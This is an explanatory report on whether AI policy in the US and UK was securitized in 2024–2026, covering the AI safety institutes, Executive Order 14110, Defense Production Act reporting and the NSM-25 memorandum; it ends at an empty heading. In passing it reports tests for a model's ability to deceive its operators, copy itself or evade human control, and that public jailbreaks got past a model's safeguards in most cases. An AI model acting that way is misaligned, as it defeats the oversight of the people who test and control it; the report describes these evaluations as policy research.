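# Signs of AI securitization in US and UK policy, 2024 to 2025

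## What is securitization, and what did civilian AI oversight look like before 2025?

Securitization is the process by which people in authority come to treat an issue as a security threat that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. Scholars of international relations have used the term since the 1990s to study migration, climate change and cyberattacks, and more recently artificial intelligence (AI). The case that AI has been securitized in the United States and the United Kingdom rests on government decisions from 2024 and 2025: a US national security memorandum on AI, new names for both countries' AI safety institutes, Pentagon contracts with leading AI companies, a federal stake in the chipmaker Intel, and a Department of Energy programme called the Genesis Mission.

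Until 2025, the US and UK governments relied largely on civilian safety oversight, meaning checks on AI risks by bodies outside the military and intelligence services that work mainly in public and under ordinary law. This oversight was new, mostly voluntary and, despite the name, not entirely civilian.

### The theory of 1998

In the 1980s and 1990s, scholars argued over how much "security" should cover beyond armies and borders. Some wanted to include the economy, the environment and cultural identity. Ole Wæver, a Danish political scientist, objected that such a list would grow until it covered all of politics. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), which he wrote with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde, examines how an issue becomes a security issue instead of trying to identify which issues truly are.

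In their account, a securitizing actor, usually a political leader or senior official, presents something as an existential threat. The referent object is what the actor wants to protect, most often the nation. The actor then calls for extraordinary measures, such as secrecy, emergency powers or the suspension of normal rules. This is a securitizing move, and it succeeds if the relevant audience, which may be a parliament, the public or a small circle of officials, accepts the claim. *Does Security exist outside of the speech act?*, published by E-International Relations, notes that speaking the language of security does not guarantee success.

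A president would make a securitizing move by announcing that a rival's AI could end the country's independence and that public hearings must therefore wait. If a minister instead asked parliament for money to study the errors that AI systems make in hospitals, opponents could dispute the amount, and the matter would stay in ordinary politics.

Under this scheme, an issue can be securitized whether or not the danger is real. Wæver, quoted in E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*, calls "securityness" "a quality, not of threats but of their handling". *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) likewise describes securitizing an issue as persuasively portraying it as a threat to survival, whether or not it is one. A grave danger can remain in ordinary politics for decades, as road deaths have, while a government can gain emergency powers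 to deal with an invented one. Evidence that AI models can help with cyberattacks therefore does not refute a claim of securitization, and proof of securitization does not show that a government exaggerated the risk.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally saw securitization as a failure of normal politics, because urgency crowds out bargaining and scrutiny. They preferred desecuritization, which means returning an issue from security treatment to ordinary politics. A reader who thinks the danger is pressing enough can use their vocabulary and still reject that preference.

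### Security without speeches

Later scholars thought this account focused too much on the leader's performance. Stritzel (2007) judged that the Copenhagen School and its followers had only begun to develop a new idea into a comprehensive theory. Other critics wanted a fuller account of the audience and the setting in which leaders speak.

The French political sociologist Didier Bigo focused on security professionals rather than leaders. Writing about migration in Europe, he examined the daily work of police forces, border guards and intelligence services, including their databases, risk profiles and shared habits. By screening migrants as potential dangers, these professionals made migration a security matter whether or not anyone declared an emergency. The political scientist Thierry Balzacq argued that policy instruments, such as an arrangement for exchanging data between agencies, can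 also securitize an issue with little public argument.

This correction matters for AI because governments seldom give speeches about national survival when they decide which agency tests a model, who reads the results and what stays unpublished. But AI is a dual-use technology, with civil and military applications, so security agencies will have some contact with almost any serious policy on it. If every such contact counts as securitization, the term no longer distinguishes one policy from another.

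Buzan and Wæver extended their theory in 2009 to include macrosecuritization, in which the thing to be protected is larger than a state, usually all of humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for both national securitization and macrosecuritization in twenty-five US texts about AI from government, technical organisations and the press. The technical organisations tended to describe a danger to all of humanity that called for worldwide coordination, while government agencies focused on more compartmentalised concerns. The two framings can coexist, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that competition between states can undermine the cooperation that a shared danger requires.

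### Bletchley and the UK institute

Humanity was the referent object at the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit focused on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the best performance of their time. Governments including China's endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). According to the UK government's press release, they agreed that such models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control, and they were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

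The summit's agenda already favoured dangers that security officials would recognise. The UK government's introduction to the summit focused on frontier safety, including the misuse of models by non-state actors. The government left bias, discrimination and mass automation to existing international processes and each country's domestic policy.

During the summit, the UK turned its Frontier AI Taskforce, which had started with £100 million earlier that year, into a permanent AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In the foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), technology secretary Michelle Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The institute's mission was to minimise surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

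This was the vocabulary of macrosecuritization, but the accompanying measures were ordinary. Ministers created a research body inside a civilian department. It was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and was not responsible for decisions to release models. Its access to models depended on pledges from the companies.

The government gave the institute four initial areas to test:

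- dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime, biological or chemical science and the acquisition of weapons
- societal impacts, among them biased outputs, psychological effects and harm to democracy
- the strength of a system's safeguards and of its protection against attack
- loss of control, for instance a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself

Ministers put both safety and security in scope and defined them separately. AI safety meant understanding and preventing harms of any kind, deliberate or accidental, at any scale from an individual to the whole world. AI security more narrowly meant protecting AI systems from malicious attack. The government also expected the institute to draw on experts from defence and national security, and argued that only governments could run evaluations that require very sensitive knowledge. In *The UK’s Contribution to Developing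 the International Governance of AI Safety*, the human rights lawyer Mando Rachovitsa credits the institute with a broad mandate and tests that ranged from chemical, biological and cyber risks to manipulation and effects on society.

### Executive Order 14110 and the US institute

Two days before the summit opened, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In it he set out eight principles for federal policy. The first was that AI must be safe and secure. The others concerned innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and international leadership. Most of the order's subjects were therefore ordinary matters of domestic government.

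The firmest obligations, however, came from national defence law. Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on the industrial needs of national defence, to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were general-purpose models that had at least tens of billions of parameters and could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples of such risks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful automated cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

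A developer had to tell the government its training plans, who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine a trained model's outputs), and how it protected both. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until officials wrote a better definition, these requirements covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of the largest computing clusters also had to report to the government.

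Biden also used emergency powers. He ordered rules requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity, and he let the Commerce Department enforce them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In a letter to the Speaker of the House sent with *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he cited an "unusual and extraordinary threat", the wording the act requires. This comes close to the 1998 model, with a threat, a nation to protect and exceptional powers. But the threat he cited was hostile cyber activity, the subject of a national emergency declared in 2015. Biden extended that emergency to cover some AI training but did not declare one over AI itself.

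Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the order as mainly risk-based. They distinguish texts that name an adversary and demand urgent, exceptional action from texts that describe conditions that might lead to harm and call for precaution. In their coding of the order, "risk" (42%) and "regulation" (20%) were the most prominent themes. The classification fits most of the document, but counting themes measures emphasis, so it gives little weight to a short clause that grants emergency powers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells do find an exceptional element in the order, because Biden treated AI differently from other risks and explicitly tied it to national security.

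Biden told his advisers to draft a separate national security memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. He signed it in October 2024 as NSM-25. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025.

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025) grew out of the order. The administration announced it at the Bletchley summit, which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo attended. The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2023) called for members of a research consortium to support the institute. NIST is the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency and does not regulate AI companies. *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), by the law firm Akin Gump, lists the institute's intended tasks, including standards for testing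 advanced models, authentication of AI-generated content, mitigation of algorithmic discrimination, and privacy. A year later, the US Department of Commerce counted about 280 members in the consortium.

### What the institutes tested, and what they published

On 29 August 2024, NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that US AISI had signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each set up a framework for US AISI to get access to major new models before and after their public release, and for joint research on how to measure and reduce their risks. US AISI planned to work closely with UK AISI in suggesting safety improvements to the companies. Such memoranda are not usually legally binding. UK AISI had already tested an earlier version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, according to a post by Anthropic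 co-founder Jack Clark that TechRepublic reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

The agreements soon led to joint pre-deployment testing, in which the two institutes evaluated models for dangerous capabilities before the public could use them. They tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the autumn of 2024 and then o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December.

Staff at each institute ran their own tests during a limited period of access and compared methods and findings. For many tasks they set the model up as an agent. Software gave the model a task and a list of tools, carried out each action it proposed in an isolated virtual environment, and returned the result so that it could propose the next one. The early version of o1 often made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its output, so the testers adapted their software and reran the full set of tests.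 The main US cyber test consisted of 40 problems from public hacking competitions (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The model had ten attempts at each problem, with a limit of 100 messages per attempt, and a problem counted as solved if one attempt succeeded. The table gives the main results, with the score of the best comparison model in brackets.

| Domain | US AISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 45% of 40 public challenges solved (35%) | 79% of "technical non-expert" tasks solved (90%) |
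| Biology | Multiple-choice research questions: broadly comparable to the best comparison models; better with specialist software | Not published |
| Software and AI development | 48% average improvement of other AI models, where 100% is the most that humans achieved (49%) | 50% of software engineering tasks solved (67%) |

By these measures, o1 was roughly level with models already on the market, except that it solved three cryptography problems that no other model tested had solved. Small differences mean little with so few tasks. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* lists o1's score on the harder "cybersecurity apprentice" tasks as 36%, but the technical report lists it as 46%.

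The institutes attached a disclaimer that the results did not indicate whether the model was safe or appropriate for release. OpenAI received the findings before it released o1, and the institutes published them on 18 December, thirteen days after the release. The Claude findings were published four weeks after that model's release and were less reassuring. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reported that publicly known jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model answer forbidden requests, got past the built-in safeguards in most cases, and that this matched earlier research on other systems. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned in the accompanying technical report that real users would probably find more ways around the safeguards. Under civilian oversight at this stage, experts tested models and published their findings after release, while the company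 decided whether to release the model.

Security agencies took part from the start. Specialists from the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reviewed transcripts of o1's attempts at the hacking problems. They advised on how realistic the problems were and what the model might do in real operations. Experts from the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health helped with biology. NIST kept the lead, published the methods and scores, and named the agencies that helped.

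The British side disclosed less. The trade association techUK (2024) had reported in February that UK AISI would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, and would publish selected results, with limits on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. UK AISI withheld its biology findings in both joint exercises. Secrecy is one of the extraordinary measures that securitization scholars look for. A civilian institute was already practising a limited form of it, in the domain closest to weapons, before either government renamed its institute.

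## How can one tell whether AI policy is being securitized?

In 2024, UK AISI was a civilian body that kept its biology results secret. Judging whether this was securitization requires weighing the secrecy against other evidence, such as who ran the institute and under what law. Most studies of AI securitization examine only the wording of public documents.

### What the wording shows

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analyzed twenty-five US texts, which they call speech acts. The press articles among them came from CNN and *The New York Times*. They marked passages with thirty codes, or thematic labels, such as "threat" and "regulation". They took the initial codes from securitization theory and added more after a first round of analysis. They then counted how often each code appeared and how often pairs appeared together.

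"Security" was the most frequent code, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" (1,135), "control" (659), "militarization" (575) and "regulation" (457). "Threat" had 383 and "adversary" 255. The pairs are more informative than the totals:

| Code | With "risk" | With "threat" | With "adversary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 145 | 90 | 25 |
| Control | 106 | 14 | 13 |
| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 1 |
| Militarization | 27 | 11 | 18 |

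Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted a distinction between two kinds of securitization from research on climate policy. Threat-based securitization points to an enemy and justifies exceptional measures such as secrecy, while risk-based securitization justifies precautions such as safety margins. In ordinary politics, officials weigh the issue against other goods and accept compromises. Patterns of word use match the distinction between threat and risk. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" about nine times as often as with "threat", and only once with "adversary", while "militarization" appeared with "adversary" fairly often.

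Two of the twenty-five texts, including a State Department statement from September 2024, contained no securitizing language, so the method can produce a negative result.

The framing also varied with the institution. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, "militarization" made up 10.67% of codings and "regulation" 3.34%. In Biden's Executive Order 14110, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference mainly to each body's mandate. Because most of the threat-based documents came from Donald Trump's first term, they also consider the president's politics, but they find the evidence inconclusive. This comparison cannot separate the two explanations, because the commission reported under Trump and Biden signed the order.

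The study is also limited by its hand-picked texts, which include government reports only if they explicitly discussed national security, technological risks or emerging threats. The results can show how such documents differ, but not how common security language is across US AI policy. The texts also predate the events of 2025. Above all, word counts do not measure power. The commission's report mentions China 696 times, but the commission could only give advice, while Biden's order compelled companies to hand over information despite its milder tone.

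Later studies share this weakness. Jakaria's *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Automation* analysed the discourse of 44 academic, policy and media documents from 2019 to 2025. Guo and Zhang's *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) took US, EU and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025 and measured which terms appeared within the same 15 words more often than chance would predict. In the US texts, "risk" had the most connections to other terms. The terms most closely linked to "safety" were "robustness" and "reliability", while "security" came tenth. In the EU texts, the terms most closely linked to "safety" were "health", then "security". Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security.

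Both US studies found more language of risk than of threat in official documents, but they interpret it differently. Guo and Zhang assume that governments have already securitized AI, and argue that the United States then turned the danger into technical problems for separate sectors, such as education, employment and finance. The same pattern would appear if the United States had simply regulated AI without ever securitizing it. Their result for "safety" is also fragile. "Robustness" appears in only 15 windows of the US texts, 14 of them shared with "safety". If the window advances one word at a time, a single mention appears in 15 windows, so the finding may rest on one sentence. Guo and Zhang also caution that policy texts may differ from enforcement.

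A larger sample does not remove the difficulty. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) compares how AI models sorted 883 policy documents by aim. The models disagreed mainly over whether a document belonged under "safety and security" or "national security", and a language test of securitization depends on that distinction.

### Five tests

Evidence about institutions and law can make up for some of these weaknesses. Each test below has an outcome that would count against securitization.

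| Test | Points towards securitization | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Officials describe a threat to survival and demand urgent action | Officials discuss costs, benefits and manageable risks |
| Authority | A military or intelligence body makes the decision | A civilian body decides, even if security agencies advise it |
| Legal instrument | Officials use emergency, defence or intelligence law | Officials use ordinary law, technical standards or voluntary agreements |
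| Classification | The government keeps criteria or results secret on security grounds | The government publishes them, or withholds only commercial details |
| Ordinary rules | Officials bypass consultation, legislation or review by courts | The usual procedures apply and people can contest the decision |

Security language is the weakest of the five signs, because people use it for many purposes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Amazon's advice to the federal government that open markets and "technological dynamism" best serve national security. Amazon was using security language to argue for fewer rules, which fits deregulation as well as securitization. Security warnings can also fail to persuade. The international relations blog Duck of Minerva notes that neoconservatives and structural realists in the United States long insisted that conflict with China was inevitable,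 yet for most of 25 years US political debate treated China more as an opportunity than a threat. Security language on its own therefore shows at most a securitizing move.

The test of authority is who makes the final decision. NIST led the 2024 evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model, so it remained a civilian evaluation even though National Security Agency (NSA) specialists reviewed the model. Governments use defence statutes for many civilian purposes, so the legal test depends on which of the statute's powers officials used and whether an ordinary law would have served.

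*High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a conceptual paper, argues that security establishments can use classification to restrict who takes part in AI programmes and to control how the public understands them. But governments also withhold information for commercial reasons, or do not publish it. Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (October 2026) that the administration had not released its framework for AI models, leaving it unclear which models the framework covered. That is a serious loss of openness, but it would count as classification only if officials had withheld the framework on security grounds.

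The test closest to the original theory is whether a policy departs from ordinary rules. Applying it requires a comparison, such as with the rules for medicines or aircraft. If drug companies must already submit test results to a regulator, a similar duty for AI developers is not exceptional merely because it is new to them.

### The Defense Production Act requirement

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, was responsible for collecting the reports that Biden required under the Defense Production Act. BIS sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 and published a proposed rule for regular reporting in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September.

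Under the proposal, a company would notify BIS each quarter if it had done a training run above the order's general threshold of 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. BIS would then send questions on the subjects listed in the order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters.

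The official language became more military over time. In January 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the survey as a way to obtain "the safety data", according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and other tech giants will have warn US government*. By September an official statement quoted in Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data* promised to "bolster our national defense". BIS argued in the proposed rule that arms manufacturers would need advanced models, and that the government had to know whether these were available, reliable and protected against attack. It also warned that foreign adversaries or non-state actors might use the models to develop weapons. But it named no enemy state and claimed no immediate danger to the nation's survival, so this security language is closer to the risk-based kind than the threat-based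 kind.

The law explains much of this wording. *The AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the president can use the Act's major powers only in support of national defence, although Congress defined that term broadly enough to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. So BIS had to present safety testing as a defence matter, whether or not officials mainly thought of it that way. The firm left open whether the definition covered the new duty.

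Authority over the reporting requirement counts mostly against securitization, because Commerce would set the technical thresholds and receive the reports. Biden told the Commerce Secretary only to consult the Director of National Intelligence and the secretaries of state, defence and energy about the thresholds. But Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security is not a purely civilian regulator, because it regularly surveys US industries at the request of the armed services and other agencies. It proposed to collect the AI reports through the same system.

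The choice of statute is the clearest sign of securitization. The Mercatus Center noted that the concerns behind Biden's AI order included algorithmic discrimination and job losses, while its authority for testing and reporting came from the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law meant to ensure the nation's defence. But presidents have also long used that law for civilian purposes. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) recounts that they have used it to speed up baby formula production, keep gas flowing to California and send supplies to Puerto Rico after a hurricane.

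Biden also used one of the Act's milder powers, demanding information. By contrast, in February 2026 Pentagon officials threatened to use the same Act to give the military wider use of Anthropic's models without the company's consent, which an industrial policy specialist told AP would be unprecedented. Biden's reporting requirement also did not rest on a declared emergency. His message to Congress, printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, tied the emergency over cyberattacks to the order's separate rules on foreign cloud customers.

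BIS would have treated the reports as confidential business information rather than classifying them. The Act forbids the government to disclose such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. This is nearly the reverse of classification, since the secrecy protects the company and national defence is the reason for lifting it. The public would still have learned little from these mandatory reports, whereas US AISI published test scores that companies had voluntarily helped it obtain.

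The evidence on whether ordinary rules were followed again points mostly away from securitization. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* exempts regulations under the Defense Production Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make rules, but imposes similar duties. An agency must publish its proposal, allow at least 30 days for comment and answer the comments in writing. It can skip these steps only for a temporary regulation, and must first find "urgent and compelling circumstances". BIS did not use this exception and accepted comments for 30 days. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, responded for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Congress also kept control of the underlying power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, nearly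 all of the Act's authorities were due to expire on 30 September 2025 unless Congress renewed them.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells similarly argue that the reporting duty fits within normal politics, because the pharmaceutical and aviation industries have comparable obligations. They think a government would probably have to securitize AI before it could register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability. BIS did not propose such controls, and gave itself no power to stop a training run or a release.

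The requirement did not last. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024, and Trump revoked the executive order two months later. Mandatory disclosure is still being proposed without the defence statute. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

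### Why scores are usually mixed

The reporting requirement shows signs of securitization in its language and legal basis, but much weaker signs on the other three tests. Mixed results like this are common because governments usually build AI policy from the statutes and agencies they already have. The United States had no general law that required AI developers to report to the government, so Biden used a defence statute and gave the work to a civilian department. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reports that his administration was also considering legislation. AI's dual use also contributes to mixed results, because it brings security specialists into the work of civilian agencies.

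The tests also overlap. The Defense Production Act required BIS to write in the language of defence, so the positive results for language and law partly have the same cause, and adding them would count one decision twice.

Scholars would weigh the results differently. *Securitization as a context-changing speech act* (Vuori, 2025) describes a long division between "philosophical" and "sociological" interpretations of the theory. A scholar focused on what speech acts do would give more weight to language, while one who studies institutions would look first at authority and procedure. The institutional evidence matters more for a claim that civilian oversight has been lost. Security language and a borrowed statute are not enough to establish that claim. A security body must also have gained decision-making power it previously lacked, or the government must have kept more secret on security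 grounds than before or set aside rules it would normally follow.

An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 shows why simply counting signs of securitization is misleading. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* explains that the order asks developers to give the government access to certain models before release, but does not require it and rules out mandatory licensing. On the legal test, it is therefore milder than Biden's requirement, which placed a legal duty on companies. But Biden's policy left a civilian department in charge, whereas Trump's order gives the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, the final say on which models the framework covers and requires agencies to assess the models' cyber capabilities through a classified process. Although the 2026 order is voluntary, it is much stronger evidence of a move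 away from civilian oversight.

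## What did the October 2024 national security memorandum change?

The National Security Agency (NSA) had a formal role in testing AI models before Trump's order of June 2026. Biden gave it that role in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, which he signed on 24 October 2024. The memorandum also made the civilian US AISI the government's main contact for companies that agreed to have their models tested.

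Biden had called for the memorandum a year earlier, in Executive Order 14110. The nearly 40-page document deals mainly with frontier models, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Biden warned that without "responsible speed" the United States risked "losing ground to strategic competitors". He did not name the competitors, but a senior official told reporters that the government feared "a strategic surprise by our rivals, such as China", as Miller and Lennett reported in *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests* (2024). Biden also listed dangers that could arise without an adversary, including accidents and human rights abuses, so the text mixes threat-based and risk-based language.

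### Who would test the models

Section 3.3 of NSM-25 put US AISI in charge of voluntary, unclassified safety testing of frontier models before their release. It listed cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy" among the risks to assess. The tests were also to address human rights, civil rights and civil liberties, but only "as appropriate". These concerns included privacy, discrimination, bias and freedom of expression.

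Biden set a quota and a deadline only for the security tests. Within 180 days, which meant by 22 April 2025, US AISI had to seek voluntary testing of at least two frontier models before their release. It had to check whether each model could:

- help with offensive cyber operations
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons
- carry out malicious behaviour on its own
- automate the development of other models with these abilities

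The memorandum set no quota for rights and bias equivalent to its two-model testing requirement. However, it also gave US AISI 180 days to write guidance for developers, which had to cover societal risks such as the use of models to harass or impersonate people. The testing requirement added little, because US AISI already had agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Biden assigned the classified work to other agencies. The NSA had 120 days to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of whether models could detect, generate or worsen offensive cyber threats. The Department of Energy had the same deadline to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear arsenal. The department also led unclassified testing for nuclear risk. For chemical and biological threats, the Departments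 of Energy and Homeland Security and US AISI had 210 days to plan classified tests together.

Under the memorandum, a developer with an unreleased model would deal first with US AISI, which would run unclassified tests. The NSA could run classified tests of the model's cyber abilities and would then have 30 days to share its results with US AISI, as far as classification rules allowed. If either agency concluded that the model could significantly harm public safety, US AISI would tell the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk, but neither agency could stop the release.

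This arrangement strengthened the civilian institute. A senior official quoted by CSIS called NSM-25 "a formal charter for the AI Safety Institute". The *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, also described it as a formal authorisation. US AISI had previously relied on its agreements with companies and the Commerce Department's support. NSM-25 gave it a presidential mandate and a claim on other agencies' test results.

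But the charter also tied the institute to the national security staff in the White House. US AISI had to share the results of its required tests with the president's national security adviser as well as the developers. Within 270 days, and then every year, it had to report to the president through the same adviser on its findings, whether the risks it found needed fixing, and how good its methods were. The Department of Energy had to submit a parallel report on nuclear risk. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former legal adviser to the National Security Council, pointed out in Just Security's *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI* that agencies had to report to the president or his adviser but not to Congress.

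The evidence from NSM-25 on the test of authority is therefore mixed. A civilian department kept the lead, but security officials gained regular access to the department's findings and a testing programme of their own. Secrecy increased through the classified tests and a classified annex on matters such as adversaries' use of AI. US AISI could still publish its own work, however, and it released its o1 results eight weeks after Biden signed the memorandum.

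### Investment, computing and procurement

Three lesser-known provisions anticipated actions that the Trump administration took in 2025.

In the memorandum, Biden told the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce and the intelligence agencies to use their existing powers to invest in "strategic domestic and foreign AI technologies and adjacent fields", and to consider whether they needed new powers. The federal government's later stake in the chipmaker Intel fits that aim, but Biden did not mention buying shares, and an agency could have followed the instruction by making grants or loans.

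Biden also wanted government computing centres that could run frontier AI. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy, with its national laboratories, had to consider large-scale AI when planning new facilities. The Department of Energy had 180 days to start a pilot project on training and running such models with computing and data from separate sources. The department's Genesis Mission later pursued a similar goal on a larger scale.

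The memorandum gave the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence 30 days to set up a working group on defence procurement. The group had to recommend changes to federal purchasing rules that would speed up AI purchases and help companies "without experienced contracting teams" to compete. According to Sorace (2024), officials told reporters that agencies were to obtain the most powerful systems, which often took "substantial efforts on procurement". The Pentagon signed its contracts with frontier developers in 2025.

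These provisions make it harder to argue that the events of 2025 broke with earlier policy, but they do not show that NSM-25 caused those events. The Trump administration had its own reasons and chose its own policy tools. Biden's memorandum also included conditions and civilian provisions. It required the procurement group to propose objective measures of safety and trustworthiness, and the National Science Foundation to share computing resources with universities, nonprofits and independent researchers.

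### Banned uses, high-impact uses and waivers

Biden left the military and intelligence agencies, not US AISI, to judge the AI they wanted for their own national security work. They had to follow the rules in the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), published the same day as a companion to the memorandum. The framework covered AI in "national security systems", the legal term for government information systems used in military, intelligence and similarly sensitive work.

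The Framework banned some uses outright. Agencies could not use AI to track people based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or sexual orientation from biometric data alone. They also could not let AI make the final decision on a person's immigration classification, and they had to keep humans involved in actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

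A second category, "high-impact" uses, remained legal but required safeguards. It covered AI whose output would be a principal basis for decisions that could create significant risks to security, rights or safety. Examples included identifying people in real time from biometrics for military or police action, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. Before using such a system, an agency had to:

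- weigh its expected benefits against its risks, and not use it if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks that remained
- check the quality of the data and test the system in realistic conditions
- look for unlawful discrimination
- train operators and guard against excessive trust in the system's output

Autonomous weapons stayed under a separate Pentagon directive.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these safeguards, but not the bans, for up to a year at a time. The officer had to find in writing that the safeguard would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The department head and the national security adviser had to be told of each waiver within three days. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had to publish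 the number of waivers every year. Civil liberties and privacy officers also had to explain each waiver in annual reports, which were to be public as far as classification allowed. If an intelligence agency waived the discrimination check on a watchlisting tool, the public total would include that waiver, but the reason might remain classified.

Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal institute focused on civil liberties, told Just Security that most of the bans were very narrow. She pointed to the word "solely", because an agency that targets someone over their speech can usually cite another factor. Breaking Defense (2024), a military news site, concluded that Biden meant to regulate sensitive uses without slowing the technology race with China.

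### Did limits speed adoption?

National security adviser Jake Sullivan presented NSM-25 at the National Defense University in Washington. He argued that private companies had given the United States a lead in AI, but that the government could waste it by failing to use the technology. He said agencies therefore had to adopt AI faster than America's rivals did.

He then defended the limits on the same grounds, arguing that officials will hesitate to experiment with a system if they doubt it is safe or reliable, so rules that increase their confidence let them move faster. He compared the Framework to early railway safety standards, which allowed trains to run faster. CSIS added that government staff often avoid new technology because they fear breaking rules they do not know about, and that a clear list of bans and approval procedures removes some of that fear.

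In a July letter published by the Brennan Center (2024), civil liberties groups called for national security programmes that were "demonstrably unbiased and effective" and that the American public could understand. When the memorandum came out, the American Civil Liberties Union complained that agencies could "police themselves", as quoted in ABC News' *New rules for US national security agencies balance AI's promise*. The Center for Democracy and Technology agreed, according to Miller's (2024) *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups*. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, wrote in Just Security that intelligence agencies would oversee their own waivers, with no mandatory external oversight board. Patel expected nearly all of the safeguards to operate "behind closed doors".

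Officials replied that the rules would encourage the development of new AI systems and help the country keep up with China, as Klepper reported in *New AI rules for national security agencies balance tech's promise* (2024). The critics' main objection was that outsiders could hardly check whether agencies kept to the limits, not that the limits would slow adoption. Neither this reply nor Sullivan's speech addressed that objection. A rule can reassure the staff who use a system even if nobody enforces it on behalf of the people the system affects. Sullivan's argument plausibly describes how officials behave, but he supported it with an analogy and gave no examples from the agencies.

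Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told Just Security that he was sceptical of promises of responsible use, but he credited Biden with protecting people more than strictly required.

Sullivan's speech is weak evidence of securitization. He spoke urgently about a foreign rival to an audience of future military and security leaders, but his remedies were faster purchasing, more visas for skilled workers and money from Congress, which are all part of ordinary politics. He also described talks with China on AI risk, held in Geneva that May.

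### What happened after January 2025

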